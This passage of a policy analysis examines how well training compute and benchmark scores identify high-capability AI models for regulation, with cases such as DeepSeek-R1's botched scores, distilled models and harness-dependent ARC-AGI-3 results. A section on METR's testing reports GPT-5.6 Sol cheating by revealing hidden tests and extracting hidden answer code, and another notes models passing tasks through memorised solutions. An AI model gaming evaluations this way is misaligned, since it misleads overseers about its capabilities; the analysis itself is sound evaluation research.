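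The developer's own results, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), are very different:

| Test | R1 in the JRC table | R1 according to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 49.9% | 84.0% |
| GPQA-diamond | 7.1% | 71.5% |
| Mathematics | 26.5% (MATH-level-5) | 97.3% (MATH-500) |
| HumanEval | 22.6% | No result |

Neither DeepSeek's commercial interest in good results nor the use of an easier mathematics test explains a gap of 64 percentage points on GPQA-diamond. MATH-500 is easier than MATH-level-5 because it draws on all five levels of the same collection of problems. With DeepSeek's figures for the first three tests and the HumanEval score of DeepSeek-V3 (the model R1 is built on), the JRC formula gives R1 a score of 3.26, higher than any model in the table. Even with a zero in mathematics, R1 would stay just above the GPT-4o cut-off of 0.993.

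The tiered procedure would have made this error harder to notice. R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro is below the 65% minimum, so testing would have stopped after one benchmark, and nobody would have seen the 7.1% that reveals the error. The study's test instructions specify the prompt style, sampling temperature and number of runs, but not a token limit, so a developer could follow them exactly and still repeat the error.

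An earlier version of the model, R1-Zero, also came close to being excluded at the first step, though there was no fault in the testing. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning (rewarding correct answers) without first showing it worked examples. By the company's figures, R1-Zero scored 75.8% on GPQA-diamond, higher than any model in the JRC table, but only 68.9% on MMLU-Pro, which would have cleared the first step by four points.

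Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that they may have missed other special cases like R1. Scores well below chance suggest some candidates. Chance is about 25% on GPQA-diamond, which has four options per question, and about 10% on MMLU-Pro. A model that scores this low has probably failed to give answers in a form that the scoring program could read. Five of the 33 models have at least one such score: R1, Llama 3.1 8B, two Llama 2 models and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. QwQ solved 80.5% of the programming exercises but answered only three of the 198 GPQA-diamond questions correctly. The researchers don't comment on this result, though the cause may well be the same as for R1.

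Some scores are also implausibly high. Llama-2-7B has 73.3% on MATH-level-5, the third-best result in the table and slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview, while the larger Llama-2-13B has zero. Llama 3 8B matches GPT-4o at 47.7%, but the much larger Llama 3 70B has 25.5%. The study doesn't explain any of these figures. The comparison that makes R1's result look so absurd depends on the Llama-2-7B score, because R1 would rank above Llama-2-7B if that model's math score were below 34%.

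Other entries may not be test results. The authors filled a few gaps with statistical estimates but don't mark which ones. Both Llama 2 models are listed at 39.3% on GPQA-diamond. No whole number of correct answers on its 198 questions gives that percentage (77 would be 38.9% and 78 would be 39.4%), but it is the average of the other 31 models' scores. So the table apparently gives two of its weakest models an average science score.

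Only the errors for R1, and perhaps QwQ, are likely to change a classification, because the Llama models are far below the cut-off with or without the errors. That is partly luck, since an extra 31 points in mathematics, given by mistake, would have moved Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a composite of 0.301, past GPT-4o. Llama-2-7B's score is probably inflated by more than that.

### Where compute and scores disagree

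Under the AI Act, compute and benchmark scores both serve as evidence of high-impact capabilities. If both were good proxies with well-matched cut-offs, they would classify nearly every model the same way. The table below compares the two measures for five models from the JRC study, using the Act's 10^25 FLOP cut-off for training compute and the GPT-4o cut-off for the composite benchmark score.

| | Composite of at least 0.993 | Composite below 0.993 |
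|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25, inferred from its scores; 0.993) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25; 0.523) |
| Less than 10^25 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24; 1.827) and Qwen2.5-72B (7.9 × 10^24; 1.108) | Llama 3.1 70B (6.3 × 10^24; −0.023) |

Meta published the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, according to the database *Compute-intensive models*. The figure for Qwen2.5-72B comes from Epoch AI. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B are calculated from the developers' parameter and token counts. The calculation for DeepSeek-V3 uses only the 37 billion parameters active for each token.

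The proxies disagree about three of the five models in the table. In each case at least one must be wrong about whether the model belongs in the class, but the table can't show which. Meta may have used its compute inefficiently, so that 10^25 FLOP overstates what Llama 3.1 405B can do. Or a very large model may have strengths, such as knowledge of rare facts, that the four tests barely measure. Alibaba may have trained Qwen2.5-72B unusually well, or on material that resembles the tests. Deciding between these explanations would require an independent measure of capability.

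The table also exaggerates how often training compute and benchmark scores disagree. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI estimated it for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus from their benchmark scores. Those estimates can't be used to check the scores independently. The remaining comparisons mainly involve companies that publish their models' parameters, including DeepSeek, which is known for getting a lot out of limited compute.

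A different cut-off would change which models the two measures classify differently. With o1-preview as the reference model, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B would be below both cut-offs, while GPT-4o would be above only the compute cut-off, if Epoch's estimate is right. The order of the models on each measure would stay the same. Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but has a lower composite score, so if the compute and score cut-offs both fall between these two models, Llama will be above only the compute cut-off and DeepSeek-V3 above only the score cut-off.

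Differences of this size are common. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to their compute, release period and developer. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores. Among the main developers' models, after allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to reach the same score as one at the 90th percentile.

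By their estimate, ten times more compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. A 41-fold difference in efficiency therefore raises them by about 1.27, roughly the difference between scoring 35% and 65%. In mathematics the gap was 186-fold. Bad data must account for some of these differences, since a botched test like R1's would look like extreme inefficiency. But even if the true gap were a quarter of the 41-fold estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25.

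### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Ranking by training compute can also put the leading models in the wrong order. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not published the figures. GPT-5 was probably the first main GPT model to use less than its predecessor, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

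How OpenAI divided its compute explains this. Until about September 2024, most developers spent roughly 100 times as much on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the post-training that follows. New methods for reasoning models then made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that, with these methods, a developer could cut pre-training spending to a tenth and get the same performance. For example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new methods could match spending $200 million and $2 million with the old ones.

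Epoch thinks competition left OpenAI no time to apply these methods at the scale of GPT-4.5, which would also have required more experiments and training data. So the company applied them to a smaller model. Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary, with OpenAI's next flagship again using more compute than GPT-4.5. If that is right, rule-makers shouldn't conclude that compute has stopped mattering. Still, a trigger set in early 2025 would have been applied to GPT-5 within months.

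Despite its size, GPT-4.5 had already failed to lead in coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", a nickname for a smaller Anthropic model. This fits the pattern, but it is weak evidence on its own because it is one analyst's belief about a company's private opinion.

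A misranking causes a misclassification only if the cut-off lies between the two models. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 probably both exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, in which case the Act treats them alike and the misranking has no effect. The result is less clear at 10^26, the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Epoch's table of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 but labels the estimate as imprecise. If the true figure were above 10^26 and GPT-5's below it, a rule based only on compute would cover GPT-4.5, the weaker model, but not GPT-5.

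The order also depends on which compute is included, and Epoch included only the final training run. OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 in total, because its spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments. Counting experiments might restore the expected order, but regulators would then need to decide which of a company's thousands of experiments belong to which model.

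### Narrow specialists

A system built for a single purpose can beat large general models on one test and be useless for everything else. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, presented the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has nearly 60,000 times as many. The Tiny Recursive Model attempts an answer to a puzzle, then improves it by running the same small network repeatedly.

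Jolicoeur-Martineau tested it on ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The model solved about 45% of the puzzles in the first version, ARC-AGI-1. In her paper's comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 37.0%, OpenAI's o3-mini 34.5% and DeepSeek-R1 15.8%. The best general model in the comparison, xAI's Grok 4, solved 66.7%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the tiny model solved about 8%, against 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

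The model had trained on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them, and it can't read or write a sentence. If a rule had used ARC-AGI-1 as its only benchmark and Gemini 2.5 Pro as its reference model, this system would have been a false positive. The JRC composite would classify it correctly, because zero on all four tests gives a total of −5.25, far below any cut-off. Using a broad set of tests instead of a single benchmark protects against this kind of error.

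The same breadth creates the opposite problem for biological models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides of DNA (the letters of the genetic code) instead of ordinary text. That works out at roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the AI Act's threshold. Evo 2 also can't answer questions in English, so it has no meaningful composite score. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological capabilities.

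Epoch AI looked for biological models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none that developers had publicly disclosed. So neither compute at the European threshold nor a composite like the JRC's would currently put any known biological model in the stricter class, regardless of its capabilities. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, addressed this by setting separate thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) recounts that developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

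That thousandfold difference reflects a problem with compute as a common measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that Governor Newsom requested, lists among compute's weaknesses that models for different kinds of data currently need vastly different amounts of it. The same number of operations may therefore indicate a leading biological model or a mediocre chatbot.

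Whether leaving Evo 2 out is an error depends on what the class is for. The AI Act reserves its systemic-risk class for general-purpose models, so a DNA model is outside it by definition. Under a rule meant to prevent the misuse of biology, leaving the model out would be a false negative if it gave real help to someone designing a pathogen. Neither its compute nor a general score can show whether it would give that help.

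Training compute also can't establish that a model is general-purpose, because specialized models can use just as much. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as likely to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines give examples of models that exceed this threshold but are not general-purpose, including models for transcribing speech, playing chess or video games, and simulating the weather. The transcription model meets both criteria, since it produces text, and the Commission excludes it only because it can't do a wide enough range of tasks.

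The exclusion spares weather forecasters unnecessary paperwork, but it requires someone to look past the number and judge what the model does. The lower threshold works because people can make exceptions to it.

### Distilled models

Distillation transfers ability from a large model to a small one. The developer has the large model (the teacher) answer many questions, then trains the small one (the student) on the answers. DeepSeek did this with R1 as the teacher and existing models from Alibaba and Meta as the students. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the students with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning, and that distillation worked better than training the small models with the same reinforcement learning as R1.

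o1-mini came third in the JRC table, with a composite of 2.525. Suppose that a student equalled its scores on MATH-level-5 and HumanEval and just reached 65% on MMLU-Pro. It would then need only about 21% on GPQA-diamond to match GPT-4o's composite, which is less than it would get by guessing. A composite score would therefore probably catch these students, provided that they got past the early exits.

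A compute threshold would miss distilled models. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on 5 billion tokens of answers takes about 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. Most of the finished system's compute comes from the student's original training, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, also below the threshold.

Counting the teacher's compute as well would not solve the problem in this case. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data in training compute, but producing a few billion tokens adds very little. Epoch asks whether the compute for training the larger model should count too when it supplies the data. Adding all of DeepSeek-V3's training would bring the Qwen student's total to about 6.8 × 10^24, still below the threshold, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama student's to almost exactly 10^25. The totals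 stay this low because DeepSeek-V3 itself did not take much compute to train, so this method would work better for the student of a very large model.

*Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities without crossing a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model after training, and letting it compute for longer when it answers. All four have legitimate uses, and developers adopt them mostly to save money, so a regulator would be wrong to treat every capable model below the threshold as an attempt at evasion.

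Small models have improved more generally. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected results for over 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests, in which case the scores overstate what small models can do in practice.

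An experiment on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, which Puri also discusses, provides more direct evidence. Open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. Benchmark tuning can't explain that result, because the experiment measured changes in people's opinions. Compute would therefore be a poor measure for a trigger concerned with persuasion. The result is weak evidence about abilities such as finding flaws in software, at which large models may still be better.

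### Few and correctable?

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of this. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) follows earlier work by Heim and Koessler in treating it as an effective initial filter. Mistakes in an initial filter are acceptable if a closer examination follows. Bommasani and colleagues start from a more critical view but reach nearly the same position, that regulators should not use compute alone but may use it as a cheap first screen. *Beyond Training* also keeps compute as a pre-screen.

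Using a compute threshold as a first screen before a closer review works better for false positives than for false negatives. If Llama 3.1 405B passes the threshold and the review shows that it doesn't belong in the class, Meta only loses some time. But DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open models at the end of 2024, fell below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the screen alone would not have sent it to review. A first screen therefore needs a threshold low enough to include models like DeepSeek-V3.

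Mertens and colleagues offer the strongest figures in favour of compute. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to scale, which suggests that the exceptions are mostly small models that few rules are meant to catch. But that figure comes from breaking down the difference in score between the best models in the first and last periods of their data, Llama 2 70B (2023) and GPT-4.5 (2025). It doesn't establish that compute correctly ranks the leading models of any one year, and the data end before the release of GPT-5.

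Defenders of composite scores can point to the JRC study's robustness tests. The 33 models form 528 pairs. The study's correlation figures imply that leaving out one of the four benchmarks and recalculating the composite changed the order of between 18 and 23 pairs, or about 4%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points reversed only nine pairs. So most of the ranking doesn't depend on a single test or on small errors in the scores.

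These checks can't detect the errors that matter most here. R1's score on GPQA-diamond was about 64 points too low, if DeepSeek's figure is right, and its other scores were too low as well. R1 therefore stays near the bottom whichever score is left out, so the ranking can be stable even if R1 is in the wrong place.

R1's error is easy to correct, probably with a larger token allowance, but someone has to notice it first. Hobbhahn and colleagues had an obvious reason to suspect R1's low score, because R1 was among the best-known models in the world when they ran the tests. QwQ was less famous, and its result drew no comment. A developer who wants to stay out of the class has little incentive to investigate a surprisingly low score.

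It is harder to say whether such errors are rare, because no published study seems to have counted the misclassified models in a defined population. The closest evidence is Epoch AI's test of its own method for inferring compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI set aside models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

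Two of the seven training compute estimates based on benchmark scores fell on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP. Qwen2.5-72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP had an estimate of 2.0 × 10^25. The error rate is therefore 29%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 71% because there are so few cases. The check also counts disagreements between scores and compute, either of which could be an inaccurate measure of capability.

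Outsiders often can't apply the compute rule with confidence. Epoch identified 33 models (coincidentally the same count as the JRC's) trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it believed were below the line but could not rule out. Its 90% confidence interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the threshold. Regulators with access to company records would have far fewer doubtful cases, but researchers calculating an error rate from public data don't have that access.

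The failure rate also depends heavily on the denominator. R1 is one confirmed failure among the 33 models in the JRC table, or 3%. But the false-negative rate covers only models that belong in the class. If those are the nine that reached the GPT-4o cut-off plus R1, the composite missed one in ten. If QwQ belongs there too, it missed two in eleven, or 18%. None of these figures is strong evidence about other models, because the table was meant only as an illustration.

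The known cases show that each type of error occurs, but not how often. People report R1 and the Tiny Recursive Model because their results are so odd, which could make errors seem more common than they are. But a model that scores slightly too low and just misses the cut-off attracts no attention, and there may be many such models.

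## How testing conditions change a classification

A model can miss a cut-off in one test and clear it easily in another that uses the same questions, because its score also depends on the harness (the software, tools, prompts and limits the tester runs it with) and on the rule for scoring its answers. If a trigger names only a benchmark and a cut-off, a developer and a regulator can test the same model honestly and put it in different classes. Article 51 of the EU AI Act mentions benchmarks without fixing the conditions for running them, and Executive Order 14409 leaves those conditions to a classified process.

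### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 belongs to the same series as the coloured-grid puzzles that the Tiny Recursive Model solved. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of moves with that of human players, so a model can finish a game and still lose points for taking more moves than they did.

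ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in September 2026 and published two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score comes from a Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets the model keep only the notes it chose to write down between moves. The higher score comes from a Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories (compaction).

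The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts. The full results show the effect of each:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
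| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's scores on the two harnesses differ by 36 points at max effort and 45 points at high effort. A cut-off of 80% would put Astra in the class at every effort setting on the Provider Adapter and at none on the Standard harness. A cut-off of 50% would include it on the Standard harness only at high effort or above. Choosing less effort wouldn't save a tester money on the Standard harness, where the max run was the cheapest, at about $26,000, and the run without reasoning cost nearly $50,000.

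A relative threshold has the same problem. The AI Act compares a model with the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, and those capabilities were also measured with a particular harness. Suppose Astra is the reference model, with a recorded score of 99.9%, and a company submits an exact copy to a laboratory that uses the Standard harness. The copy would miss the cut-off by at least 37 points.

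Journalists made a similar mistake when Astra came out. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on a different harness, the Standard one. TNW admitted that its own coverage had done the same. Astra is still far ahead when both models use the Standard harness, with 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%.

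OpenAI had already traced much of the effect to two settings in an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's public games, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later pointed to the same conclusion.

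### Cheating and the time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol could change by a factor of more than 20 even with the same harness. The time horizon is METR's main measure, and Ho and colleagues checked their capability estimates against it. To calculate it, METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't measure how long the model itself can run.

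METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same agent harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical cut-off of 40 hours, about a working week.

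| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Class with a 40-hour cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Outside |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Inside |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Inside |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Lowering the cut-off would not make the decision easier. For example, Sol would still fall below a 20-hour cut-off under the standard rule, but that cut-off would be well within the confidence interval.

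If cheating counts as failure, a model gets no credit for work it did not do, but 11.3 hours could be too low because the model might have been able to solve the task properly. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for a week's work when it may only have found the answers. Discarding the attempts avoids both problems but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the horizon, which is why the interval is so wide.

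How best to score a run in which the model exploits a flaw in the test also depends on the trigger's purpose. Extracting an answer key is not evidence that a model can automate research. But if the trigger concerns hacking, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is evidence of that skill, and recording the run only as a "failure" would hide it.

Sol's score could not settle the question, so METR relied on judgement. From the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It also judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is consistent with the standard estimate, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.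 OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Even without much cheating, a time horizon is a rough measure. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR also believes that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories using the same scoring rule could therefore get different horizons.

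### Defects in the tests

Some benchmarks mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified, part of which Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for their composite, has 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and must repair the code so that it passes tests the model can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only problems that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of all 500, and there may be more among those that weren't audited.

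Most of the flawed problems had tests that required details missing from the description. In one case, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", but that name does not appear in the description. A programmer who fixed the fault with a differently named function would fail the tests.

Models can pass such tests if they have memorised the original repair from their training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. It also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original repairs or details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. Flawed tests therefore lower the scores of models that solve the problems without having seen the answers, and memorised repairs raise the scores of those that have.

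Both effects are large enough to change a classification. Suppose a model solves 90% of the 418 problems not known to be flawed and none of the 82 flawed ones, for a score of about 75%. A second model with the same programming skill has also memorised the repairs for 31 of the flawed problems, so it scores about 81%. A cut-off of 80% would put the two models in different classes only because the second had memorised those repairs.

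OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher classified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken. Human engineers counted 249, so the estimate is roughly 30%. Again, some tests reject correct work, while others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers chose insufficient checking as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

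The best published pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have guessed the unstated requirements, benefited from weak tests or had access to the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A regulator who had followed OpenAI's first recommendation, to switch to SWE-bench Pro, would have replaced one defective test with another.

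In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

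Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction to Tier 4, while the order of the models stayed similar. After such a correction, a cut-off set at a reference model's score would still select similar models if someone retested the reference model, but a fixed percentage would not. OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 35.4% on the old Tier 4, and The Decoder reported a score of about 75% on the new one. With a cut-off of 50%, GPT-5.5 would have entered the class in June although its developer had changed nothing.

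The correction can't explain the whole increase, however. A score of 35.4% corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems in the old version. Even if GPT-5.5 solved those 17 again and the 12 corrected problems, it would have solved only 29 of the 41 private problems in the new version, or 71%. Different test settings or chance must account for at least a small part of the rise.

Technical failures can also count as wrong answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in July 2025 connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems in a test of xAI's Grok 4, which scored 2%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% with three unanswered problems marked wrong, and would have scored 25% if it had solved them. In November 2025 Epoch raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. A more severe form of this problem put DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom of the JRC table.

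### Chance near the cut-off

Even a perfect test with fixed conditions gives a different score when the questions change. In the JRC's tiered procedure, a model needs at least 40% on GPQA-diamond, which has 198 questions. Suppose that a model would get 42% right if it could answer every question of this kind that the authors might have written. The standard error, which is the typical distance between its score and that true rate, is:

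√(0.42 × 0.58 / 198) ≈ 0.035

The score will therefore typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points (one standard error). The cut-off is 2 points, or 0.57 standard errors, below the model's true rate, so under a normal approximation the model scores below the cut-off about 28% of the time. A model with a true rate of 38% has about the same chance of scoring above it.

Repeating the test removes only part of the error. A model often gives different answers to the same question on different runs, and averaging many runs reduces this variation. But the average still depends on which 198 questions the benchmark includes.

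Averaging repeated runs helps little when most of the error comes from the choice of questions. For example, a model might always answer 30% of questions correctly, always get 46% wrong, and get the other 24% right half the time, which again gives a true rate of 42%. The choice of questions then contributes a standard error of 3.0 points and run-to-run variation contributes 1.7 (the total is 3.5 because the errors combine as squares). Averaging ten runs cuts the run-to-run part to about 0.6 points, but the total falls only to 3.1, and the chance of missing the cut-off falls from 28% to 26%. Halving the total error of a single run would take about 800 questions.

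If a legislature defined the class by the average score on these exact 198 questions, only run-to-run variation would matter, but the class would then be based on performance on those questions rather than scientific ability in general. Comparing a model with a reference model on the same questions is a better partial remedy. If the questions happen to be easy, both models score higher, and some of the error cancels out.

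FrontierMath's Tier 4 is much smaller, and its results show how much the choice of problems can matter. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old version, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones. With a cut-off of 40%, the model's class would depend on which set the tester used.

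Epoch AI does not consider that difference statistically significant, but its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports similar results for GPT-5.2 Pro, with 18% on the problems visible to OpenAI and 50% on the withheld ones. The withheld problems may be easier. The results also don't suggest that OpenAI's access inflated its scores, since its models did worse on the problems it could see.

A model can get the same score on two runs without solving all the same problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in the ChatGPT web application and six on Epoch's usual harness, for a total of eight different problems. Its score was 13% on each run, but 17% if solving a problem in either run was enough.

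### Best obtainable and ordinary performance

Elicitation is the work testers do to get the best performance from a model. They may write better prompts, add tools, allow more tokens or try several harnesses. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one with fewer safeguards, and a guide to its Codex harness. Elicited scores can be much higher than those a typical user gets with default settings and a single attempt.

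A trigger for classifying misuse risk should use the best score that a capable and motivated user could obtain with realistic resources. Someone who wants to break into a hospital network will choose the most effective harness and try again after a failure. Ordinary performance matters more for harms from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, because few patients will optimise their prompts. Most existing triggers, including the one in Executive Order 14409, concern dangerous capabilities, so the best obtainable score is usually the relevant one.

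No test can establish that score with certainty, because somebody may later find a better harness. A score above the cut-off is therefore stronger evidence than a score below it, as long as the model didn't cheat or rely on memorised answers. ARC Prize also ran Astra in an advanced harness called PRO-LONG, where it wrote and ran its own programs to read the game board, search for routes and check its predictions. ARC Prize regards the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is a good reason not to compare them with the results of human players who had no such tools. But an attacker would have both the model and the tools, so a misuse trigger should count their combined performance.

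The argument for a fixed protocol is that it makes scores comparable. If every model gets the same prompts, tools and token limits, a company can't improve its position by hiring better test engineers, and another laboratory can repeat the result. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, says it used a uniform set-up in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* to compare models fairly. ARC Prize likewise intends its Standard harness to show how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and expects a future general AI to solve the games under those conditions.

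Identical conditions can still suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and its products let them do so. A harness that deletes this reasoning puts them at a disadvantage against models that depend on it less. The Standard harness leaves out the context management that ordinary customers get, so it measured neither Astra's best obtainable score nor its performance in ordinary use.

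Maximum elicitation reduces false negatives. With a hypothetical cut-off of 30% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's changes to two settings would have moved GPT-5.6 Sol into the class. But the result then depends on the tester's skill and budget, and the developer usually knows best how to get a high score. OpenAI had a strong reason to look for the cause of an embarrassing result. If a high score had brought burdensome duties, OpenAI would have had a reason to leave the settings alone, which could have kept the score low without the model deliberately underperforming.

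A workable rule could combine the two approaches by having every developer run a fixed protocol and also test the model with the tools and settings that it offers customers. The higher result would decide the class. ARC Prize already plans to report results from both of its harnesses. The rule would still not measure what an expert attacker could add, but it would have put Astra in the class at any cut-off up to 99.9%. It would also put more models in the class, so it suits duties for which wrongly including a model does little harm.

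The rule would have to average several runs on each harness before choosing the higher result, because the best single run may be high by chance. Suppose a model averages 38% on a fixed set of questions, with a run-to-run error of 1.7 points. It has about a 12% chance of reaching 40% on a single run, but about a 47% chance of doing so at least once in five runs.

Repeated attempts at the same task are a different case if the user can tell which attempt worked. An attacker who tries five exploits needs only one to succeed, and a failed attempt may have few consequences for the attacker. A trigger for that kind of harm could reasonably count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, provided the rule states the number of attempts and the reference model gets the same number.

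## Why equal capability need not mean equal risk

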